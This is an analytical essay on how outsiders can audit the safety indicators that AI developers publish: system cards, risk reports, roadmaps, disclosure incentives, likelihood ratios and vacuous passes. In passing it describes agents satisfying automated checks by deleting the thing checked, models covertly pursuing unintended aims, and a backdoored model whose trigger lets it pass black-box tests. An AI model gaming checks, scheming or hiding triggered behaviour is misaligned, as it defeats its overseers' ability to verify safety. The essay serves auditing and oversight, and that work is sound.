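# Auditing the safety metrics that AI developers report about themselves

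## What AI developers report about safety and what it means to audit it

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish a lot about their safety, including test results, descriptions of safeguards, estimates of risk and, lately, figures on how they use AI in their own research. Much of this consists of *indicators*, which are numbers or yes/no statements that a developer publishes as evidence about safety. The developer usually chooses, defines and computes them, so an outsider who wants to know how good the evidence is has to check the work of a party with an interest in a good result. Such checking is generally called auditing, though people use the word for several different activities.

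In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures on the AI agents it uses internally. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing code and running it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic stated that 100% of the agents' actions pass through an online monitor before execution, and that the monitor can block them. If the count is right, every counted action was checked. The percentage does not show how well the monitor recognises harmful actions, or whether Anthropic could have arrived at any other figure. Both questions may have reassuring answers, but finding them requires other evidence.

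### The documents

Most safety reporting is based on a safety policy, in which a developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contain *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic training make a biological weapon. The policy therefore establishes in advance which test results matter most, but developers report the results elsewhere.

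Developers usually report their safety metrics in a *system card*, a document published with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers usually test a system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Some tests measure what the system is able to do, in hacking or biology for example, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Outside testers run some of these tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that system cards frequently cite outside testers' findings, and that some of these testers had access to non-public information. System cards follow model releases rather than a fixed schedule, and the amount of detail on method varies. NPR found that it can be scant.

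A *risk report* is a periodic document in which a developer makes a case for how much risk its models pose. Anthropic added these reports to its safety policy in February 2026 (Anthropic 2026, log of policy versions). Under the version in force since July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic 2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic has to give its evidence about what the models can do, describe its safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

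The arguments in these reports can be long. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misalignment (models acting on aims that their developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. Most are judgements expressed in words rather than numbers, such as that one kind of misalignment is "very unlikely" or that the expected harm from another is "low". The report cites test results and monitoring figures as evidence for these judgements, and an appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models and the limitations of that monitoring.

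Anthropic also keeps a safety roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, stresses that these goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic has said that falling short would reflect poorly on it. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. The indicator is a yes/no measure of whether the goal was met, and Anthropic set the goal, ran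 the comparison and announced the outcome.

The newest form is the periodic post of metrics, which is where the monitoring statement comes from. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish these figures regularly. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had posted an account of its progress towards automated research, in which it mentioned that it had widened the coverage of its monitoring systems after a security incident. Academic proposals for such metrics are slightly older. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how far automation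 has gone, and suggested tracking quantities such as the capital share of spending on AI research.

Some of this reporting is also becoming a legal matter. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, offers a common template for the risk reports on internal AI use that California, New York and the European Union now call for.

### Who relies on them

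Anthropic addressed its September figures to the public, third parties and governments. Brundage and colleagues list more readers, including businesses and agencies that must decide whether to adopt an AI system, investors who finance it and insurers who might cover the damage. Few of these readers can produce the figures themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says access to evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Employees are also readers, and they have better access. Anthropic's policy promises at least 200 of its employees the full text of each risk report, while the public gets a redacted version.

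Investors read safety indicators too, as became clear in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November amendment to the company's prospectus, in which Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the course of the company's research. Still, someone who read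 only the prospectus would get a rather different idea of where Anthropic stood from someone who read only the system card.

### What an auditor may be asked to find out

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both. They distinguish *verification*, which means confirming that a specific claim is true (such as a figure for the computing power used in training), from *evaluation*, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or an organisation. These terms describe what auditors do, but a reader of a published indicator needs to know which of three questions about it the auditor has answered, and the word "audit" tends to obscure the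 differences between them.

An example from outside AI makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a restaurant reports that it measured the temperature of 100% of last month's meat deliveries before putting them in the cold store.

To check whether the restaurant computed the figure correctly, an inspector can compare the delivery notes with the temperature log and count. The figure depends heavily on the *denominator*, the set of cases that a rate covers. If the restaurant left out the deliveries that arrive before the kitchen opens, the share for all deliveries may be well below 100%, even if the arithmetic is correct. Two honestly chosen denominators can also give different figures. Anthropic, for example, reported the share of its computing power that goes to safety both for its AI research as a whole and for the part that AI drives, and the results differed.

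*Does the figure measure what the restaurant claims?* Customers will take it as a statement about whether the meat is safe, but the log may contain readings that a cook took by holding the thermometer against the outside of a box. *Construct validity* is the technical term for whether a measure tracks the property its users take it to measure. Recounting the log can't settle that. The inspector has to know something about meat, and would ideally compare the readings with laboratory tests on a sample of the deliveries. With AI, the properties include oversight, alignment and dangerous capability, which are much harder to define than spoilage. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

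*Could the figure have come out badly?* If the door of the cold store unlocks only after somebody types in a temperature, every delivery in the store will have a reading. The log is complete and the thermometer may be excellent, but the restaurant would have reported 100% whatever the state of the meat. The lock may be a sensible precaution, but the inspector will learn about it only by looking at the door, because nothing in the log will look wrong.

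An indicator can pass one of these checks and fail another, and each check requires different work. Checking the computation requires access to the underlying records. Checking construct validity requires knowledge of the subject and an independent measure for comparison. To find out whether a bad result was possible, an auditor needs the indicator's exact definition and an understanding of how the developer built the system behind it. An auditor who has only redone the arithmetic can truthfully claim to have audited the figure, but readers will probably assume the audit covered more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics and criteria instead of merely validating an approach the company has already chosen. Without that freedom, an auditor probably could not check much beyond the computation.

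### Internal review, external evaluation and assurance

Internal review is checking done by the developer's own staff. Under Anthropic's policy, subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a risk report, and the company then collects internal comments on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report and the comments after that decision. The August 2026 report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. Insiders have the best access to the facts, but Brundage and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully foresee the outside risks of what they build, and that their commercial reasons to want a favourable answer may lead to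 pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

In an external evaluation, an outside party tests the model or examines the developer's argument and reaches its own conclusion. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR received a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold by then. In its review of the previous edition, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and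 on months of public use without credible reports of trouble. An evaluator may therefore endorse a developer's conclusion without vouching for the indicators behind it.

Outside readers cannot always follow the evaluator's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that redactions had made METR's companion study of the company's pace of research harder for others to check. But Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what employees have. Anthropic expects them to monitor, among other things, metrics like those in its September post.

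*Assurance* is more formal. An independent party states whether a report meets given criteria and how confident it is in that conclusion. An evaluator can follow whatever looks interesting, whereas an assurance provider has to reach a conclusion about criteria set before the work begins. Financial auditors provide assurance on company accounts. AI developers have little of it so far, and Brundage and colleagues consider the more demanding of the assurance levels they propose not yet feasible. The nearest thing in Anthropic's policy is a commitment to commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether the company kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover substantive outcomes, so a clean result could establish that the risk reports appeared on time and went to the right people for approval, but not that the estimates of risk in them were sound.

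It is unclear how far other developers will go towards assurance. On 29 September 2026, President Trump unveiled a document in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged, as NPR reports, to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The "or" appears to let a company choose between a formal conclusion against set criteria and a few days of testing by a team that reports whatever it finds.

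## How developers choose which safety indicators to publish

A developer makes at least six choices about a safety indicator before anyone outside the company sees it: what to measure, how to define it, which cases and what period to count, what result counts as a pass, whether to publish, and whether to keep publishing. A developer can make all of these choices honestly, yet other equally honest choices could have given readers a different impression. An auditor who starts from the published figure accepts the choices behind it.

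### What to measure and how to define it

Developers' choice of measures determines which risks readers learn about. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material, checks the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Among the published cards, only those for OpenAI's Sora models have sections on child safety and abuse material. OpenAI's card for DALL-E 3 covers explicit content in general but has no test aimed at children, and Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 cover neither. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma have no public card. The paper warns against treating missing documentation as missing safeguards. A reader comparing the cards for Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 will therefore learn that OpenAI tested for this risk, but not which model is more likely to produce the material.

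Definitions matter most when a developer later has to decide whether it has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind's safety framework once included a threshold for AI "substantially accelerating" research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that DeepMind later removed both the number and the dates, and now uses "historical rates" as the comparison. DeepMind's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Suppose DeepMind found that AI had made its research 2.2 times as fast as in 2020–2024. It could hardly deny having reached the threshold under the old wording, but the new wording is consistent with either answer. Anthropic's comparable threshold could be read in two ways until April 2026, when Anthropic specified which it meant.

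### Denominators, periods and pass marks

Zhu's study also shows how much the choice of denominator can change a result, even when the researcher has no product to sell. Zhu measured the share of changes to safety frameworks that a reader could not identify from the developers' own accounts of their revisions. That share is 64% when counted by individual commitment and 49% when counted by section of the document. The figures differ because developers often describe changes by theme. If an announcement mentions a theme only loosely, and the researcher divides that theme into three commitments, one unidentified change becomes three. Zhu publishes both figures, but a developer that wanted to look open about its revisions would have a reason to publish only the lower one.

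The choice of testing interval can have a similar effect. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said its teams had used the extra time to draw out the model's abilities better, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This reason is plausible, but an evaluation that takes three months and three days is late under the old rule and almost three months early under the new one, so meeting the deadline is now weaker evidence of how often Anthropic tests its models.

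In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections that its policy required for models above certain capability thresholds. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only one kind of insider from the attackers that the protections had to stop, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An amended footnote excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. A company that could keep out criminals but not a skilled employee acting alone would have found the standard easier to meet after the change, even without improving its defences. Anthropic described the revision as minor and disclosed it in a changelog, but someone who saw only the statement that Anthropic met the standard would not have known about the change.

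Many pass marks are so vague that developers don't need to change them to pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not due only to criteria that no AI company could meet.

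All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. For major steps, such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that this wording makes it hard to tell whether a developer has kept its commitments. A company that promises to act "as appropriate" and then does nothing can say that no action was appropriate. The percentages deserve some caution, because the scoring involved judgement and covered whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. The finding on vague wording is better supported, because the study quotes the passages behind its scores. It has also held up fairly well. Seven experts graded nine companies in July for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which notes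 that even the fuller frameworks developers had published since the study by Stelling and colleagues sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

### Whether to publish

In economic theory, companies should find it hard to withhold bad results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981 about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. To apply it to AI, suppose that every developer has measured its monitor's *catch rate*, the share of harmful cases that the monitor detects, and that the results are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Suppose also that publishing costs nothing and that developers may stay silent but cannot lie.

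If no developer publishes its catch rate, readers will assume that each developer's rate is 50%, the average. Every developer above 50% then gains by publishing. Once those developers have published, readers know that the silent ones are between 0% and 50%, and lower their guess to 25%. Developers above 25% then gain by publishing, and this continues until only those with the worst possible result have nothing to gain, so staying silent amounts to admitting that result. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

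Unravelling depends on readers knowing that the developer has a result. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when they don't. Suppose that only half of the developers have measured their catch rate, that readers cannot tell which half, and that the monitors in both halves are equally good on average. Developers that measured a rate above about 41% then publish it, and those with lower rates stay silent. The silent group consists of the half that did not measure, with an average of 50%, and the developers that measured less than 41%, with an average of about 21%. Together they average 41%, so a developer whose monitor catches 35% of harmful cases looks better if it says nothing.

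Readers of AI safety documents usually cannot tell whether a missing test result is bad news, because even widely used model and system cards differ in which evaluations they report (*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 2025). *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for more consistent reporting, would have evaluators disclose whether they also tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results. They would also explain how they deal with "file-drawer" risks, meaning the risk that unwelcome results go unpublished. If developers routinely gave this information, readers would have better grounds for treating a missing result as bad news.

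Grossman and Milgrom's argument also assumes that everyone reports on the same scale. An AI developer has many possible indicators, and it can fill the silence with those that look good. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent indicators, and that nothing about its safety has improved, so that each indicator has a 50% chance of looking better than last time. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely combinations of good and bad results. In 6,196 of them (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845), no more than four indicators look good. The chance that at least five look good is therefore

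1 − 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 99.4%.

A company that plans to publish five good figures can almost always find them, even if safety has not improved. If safety has improved enough to give each indicator an 80% chance of looking good, the chance of finding five is just under 100%. Because the two probabilities are nearly equal, readers can learn almost nothing from the five figures about whether safety improved. If the company had registered the same five indicators in advance, all of them would look good about 3% of the time without any improvement and about 33% of the time with it, so a good result would be some evidence of improvement.

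It would also help readers to know how many indicators the company could have chosen from. If they knew it tracked 20 and expected it to publish every good result, they would conclude from five good figures that the other 15 had looked bad. In practice, indicators are not independent, because one change in a model or a monitor may affect several. If all 20 always moved together, the chance of finding five good ones without any improvement would fall to 50%, which is still high.

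Outsiders can avoid the selection problem by setting the list of questions themselves, but they still depend on what developers publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments that companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards, on matters such as safety testing and security, into 30 yes/no indicators that used the commitments' own words. They then scored 16 companies on evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

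Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need in order to copy a trained model. The average was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. These scores are weak evidence of how well the companies guard their models, because a zero means only that the search did not find sufficient evidence, and a company may have good reason not to describe its security. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish, and they see the lack of any way to check as a flaw in the commitments.

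### Whether to keep publishing

Readers can follow an indicator over time only if the developer keeps reporting it in the same form. The best-known measure of whether developers do this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, from the training data to the effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports much larger drops for Meta, from 60 to 31, and Mistral, from 55 to 18.

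In 2025 the index team revised its indicators for the first time and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some of the fall may come from these changes, so the figures do not show that companies withdrew almost a third of what they used to publish. AI21 Labs is a clearer case of withdrawal. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model, and in 2025 it did not, though it was still one of the three highest scorers.

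The index is also an informal test of the unravelling argument, because everyone can see which questions each company left unanswered. Yet Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, readers penalize companies for unanswered questions much less than the argument requires.

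A developer can also keep publishing a document while changing what it promises. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with the developers' own accounts of their revisions, and compared consecutive versions commitment by commitment. The comparison covered twelve pairs of versions, and for eight of them the developer had published some account of what changed. These eight pairs contained 392 material changes, such as changes to the scope, threshold or strength of a commitment. The developers' accounts left out 118 of these changes (30%) entirely, and for another 134 (34%) they mentioned the general area of the change but not its direction or substance. These two groups together make up the 64% figure.

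Excluding newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes across all twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. Readers could not identify 70% of these changes from the developers' accounts, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. OpenAI, for example, had promised to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

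Anthropic's practice is better than most. For five of the seven revisions to its policy, it published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change. It did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that version and found that Anthropic's account did not identify 58 of them, including the removal of a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards.

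The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. The difference between weakened and strengthened commitments is more convincing because it appeared in seven of the eight pairs, but it does not establish a motive. People who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added. Zhu argues that developers should have to list every material change and its direction. Californian law requires a developer to justify changes to its framework, and the European Union's code of practice requires a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, but a developer can satisfy either with a general description.

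### Goals that a developer sets and grades itself

A developer that sets its own goals and then reports its progress makes all six choices at once. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a useful case because the company keeps a dated log of changes and an archive of earlier goals. By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had recorded these outcomes, among others:

| Goal | Outcome according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
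| Write an internal report on data retention | Completed in March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal with a date |
| Publish policy proposals for governments by 1 July | Fulfilled, in its view, by its Advanced AI Framework |
| Finish the first phase of two experimental security projects by 15 May | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved" in October, with one project renamed |
| Check training data and models against Claude's constitution, the document on how Claude should behave, by 1 October | Retired in October, with some parts done |
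| Build a method for finding jailbreaks that outperforms the bug bounty by 1 January 2027 | Completed in October |

None of the entries describes a goal as missed, although Anthropic admits some shortfalls. It says, for instance, that the security prototypes came without matching physical controls and that its tests with deliberately misaligned models were less extensive than it had intended. These admissions appear under "broadly achieved" and "retiring", so anyone who counts only completed and missed goals will not see them.

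The constitution goal included a systematic oversight process for training data. Anthropic tried such a process on a sample and stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The data may well have been fine, but the new process may also have missed the same problems as the existing reviews. The log does not contain enough information for readers to tell.

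The goals also differ in how much meeting them can show. In its April entry on the security projects, Anthropic marked a goal as complete because it had chosen two projects and begun work on them, steps almost entirely within its control. The jailbreak goal included a comparison that Anthropic could have lost. According to Anthropic, its automated system attempted eight questions from the bug bounty, each against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. This is fairly strong evidence for this kind of safeguard, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's other systems. At the time of the entry, the company had not yet published the detailed account that outsiders would need to judge whether the comparison was fair.

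Another goal, due in July 2027, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Anthropic wrote the list, can change it before the deadline, and will decide what counts as a strong majority. So far it has broadened the goal, adding platform security and the physical security of datacentres in October. The company says it will strive not to make goals less ambitious merely because it cannot carry them out, but readers would have to rely on its own account of why it made any particular change.

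The roadmap has mattered more since version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. GovAI explains that the policy commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant roadmap goals once its models reach the threshold for automated research. Anthropic can rewrite the roadmap, so it can change what this firm commitment requires. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects more generally that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

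The objection is fair for the roadmap, since Anthropic announces the verdicts itself. It is weaker for risk reports, because a later revision of the policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight body, request an external review of a report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, argues for treating them as works in progress and revising them often, because companies learn which requirements help only by trying them. Anthropic's review of 2024 gives examples of such revision. Besides the late evaluation, it listed three other departures from the letter of the policy, including tests that lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and its response to three of them included changing the policy.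 Each change may have been sensible, but a company's good record of compliance is weak evidence that its rules constrain it if the company can both excuse a breach and rewrite the rule.

### Good and bad reasons for discretion

Developers need some discretion because the science is young and a fixed measure can turn out to be a bad one. Anthropic's early policy assumed that tests could provide a safety margin for models trained with six times as much computing power, but the company later found that its methods could not support such predictions with confidence. Holding it to the original measure would have produced an unreliable number. Stelling and colleagues, who criticize vague commitments, accept that leaving room for judgement may be pragmatic while so much remains technically uncertain.

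Some information is also dangerous to publish, or the company has no right to share it. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid revealing too much about its defences to attackers, though all full-time employees, the board and the trust receive the complete version. A precise account of what a monitor misses would help both auditors and people trying to evade the monitor. Wang and colleagues add that companies may lack the authority to reveal what they have shared with governments or with one another.

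Developers can also withhold information out of self-interest. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* suggests that some forms of documentation never caught on because developers feared exposing possibly unlawful use of training data. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company withheld a result to protect the public or itself.

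Still, there are good reasons for only some kinds of secrecy. Wang and colleagues think companies could probably publish more about their conduct without harming their finances, reputation or security. The risk of misuse may justify keeping a monitor's weaknesses secret, but it is hard to see how it could justify concealing how many indicators a company considered, or that it changed a definition between reports.

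## When an indicator cannot come out badly

A developer's choices of definition, denominator and pass mark can leave an indicator with only one possible result. An indicator is *satisfied by design* if its definition, or the way the developer built the system, guarantees a favourable value whether or not the system is safe. An indicator that could come out badly but almost never would is nearly as uninformative. Probability theory offers a way to measure how strongly a good result supports the conclusion that the system is safe.

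### How much a pass should reassure a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is unsafe. The odds that it is safe are then 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a reported pass is the probability of a pass if the system is safe, divided by the probability of a pass if it is unsafe. As DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby explain on the forum LessWrong, a reader only needs to know how many times more probable the evidence is in one case than in the other, not how probable it was overall.

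An indicator that always passes has a ratio of 100% / 100% = 1, so a pass leaves the odds that the system is safe at 4 to 1 and the chance that it is unsafe at 20%. An indicator that passes 95% of the time if the system is safe and 30% if it is unsafe has a ratio of 95% / 30% ≈ 3.17. A pass then raises the odds to about 12.7 to 1 and lowers the chance that the system is unsafe to 1 / 13.7, or about 7%.

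Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such systems, 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe. About 76 of the safe ones pass, along with 6 of the unsafe ones, so 6 of the 82 systems that pass are unsafe. Of the 18 that fail, 14 are unsafe, so a failure would raise the reader's estimate that a system is unsafe from 20% to 78%. A pass is reassuring only because the system could have failed. An indicator that is certain to pass leaves the estimate at 20%, and publishing more of them does not help, because the combined ratio of ten such indicators is 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1.

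Many indicators have a ratio only slightly above 1. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the ratio for a common type of test, in which researchers give a model a fixed list of prompts and count the harmful answers. Suppose there are none in 520 attempts, and the question is whether the model's true rate of harmful answers is at some worrying level or at half that level. (Kaur divides the unsafe probability by the safe one, so the ratios here are the other way up.)

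| Worrying rate of harmful answers | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | A 20% chance of "unsafe" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 1.003 | 20% |

Each row has the same test and result, but the result is strong evidence about a common harm and almost none about a rare one. Kaur uses this to defend safety tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless. The figures assume that the 520 attempts are independent, but Kaur notes that real test sets contain many variations on a few templates, which makes a clean result even weaker evidence.

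Some statisticians prefer not to start from a prior probability such as the 20%. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing leads to a similar standard without one. As *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) explains it, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. An indicator that passes in all circumstances does not meet this condition. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the same logic to construct validity. It treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what its makers intend as a hypothesis, and proposes a test that the claim would probably fail if it were false.

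In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. For each claim in the argument, they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered with grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than numerical ratios, because the estimates would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

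The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on the claim as well as the evidence, and an indicator may be informative about one claim but not another. Recognising an uninformative indicator is usually easier than estimating the likelihood ratio of an informative one, because an auditor only has to ask whether an unsafe system would have produced the same result.

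### Vacuous passes in formal verification

Computer scientists have studied one kind of empty result in detail. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a design meets a written requirement. One method, model checking, uses a program to examine every possible run of a model of the design. A typical requirement for a computer chip is that the part that answers requests eventually answers every request it receives. If a design error stops every request from reaching that part, it receives none and leaves none unanswered, so the program reports a pass.

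The program is correct, because in logic a statement of the form "if a request arrives, an answer follows" is true whenever no request arrives. Engineers call this a *vacuous pass*, meaning that a design meets a requirement only because the situation the requirement covers never arose. They cannot tell from the pass alone whether the chip answered every request or received none.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM were the first to treat the problem formally, and they developed an efficient way to detect it. In their experience, typically 20% of requirements passed vacuously when engineers first ran formal verification on a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the requirement or the assumptions about the chip's surroundings. The 20% comes from one group's work on hardware, so it can't be used to estimate how many AI safety indicators are empty.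 But the engineers had written the requirements to find their own errors and had no reason to want an easy pass, so empty indicators can evidently arise without any wish to mislead.

Ben-David and Kupferman explain in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that most detection methods change the requirement and check whether this affects the result. An engineer could replace "every request eventually receives an answer" with "every request is eventually followed by something impossible". If the check still passes, there were no requests. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) develops the theory further.

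Commercial tools now check for rules that cannot fail. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation for a tool that verifies programs, gives the example of a rule about token balances that begins by looking up the balance of account zero. The program always refuses that lookup, so no run gets past the first step and the rule cannot fail. The tool's vacuity check adds a statement that is always false to the end of each rule. If a rule still passes, no run reached that statement, so the rule never tested the program.

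Checks on AI agents can have the same defect. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, looked for it in their own software, in which an automatic check decides whether an agent has finished a task. They found 47 checks that an agent could satisfy by removing the thing to be checked, for instance by deleting the file it was supposed to correct. All 47 were in code that had passed review and shipped. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it examined only citations that resembled those on its list of genuine sources, so it missed an invented case from an unknown series of law reports. The count comes from one group's code, so it is little evidence of how common the defect is elsewhere.

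### Routes to an empty indicator

An AI developer can end up with an empty safety indicator in several ways. The examples below are invented.

An indicator cannot come out badly if the condition it refers to never arises. For example, a developer could truthfully report that no employee who raised a safety concern waited more than a week for a reply if it had no channel for raising concerns and received none. Publishing the number of concerns would reveal the problem. A condition that arises very rarely has almost the same effect. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only after a certain trigger and otherwise produces the same outputs as a safe model. If one query in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including it. The unsafe model would pass about 99% of the time, even if it misbehaved visibly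 at every trigger.

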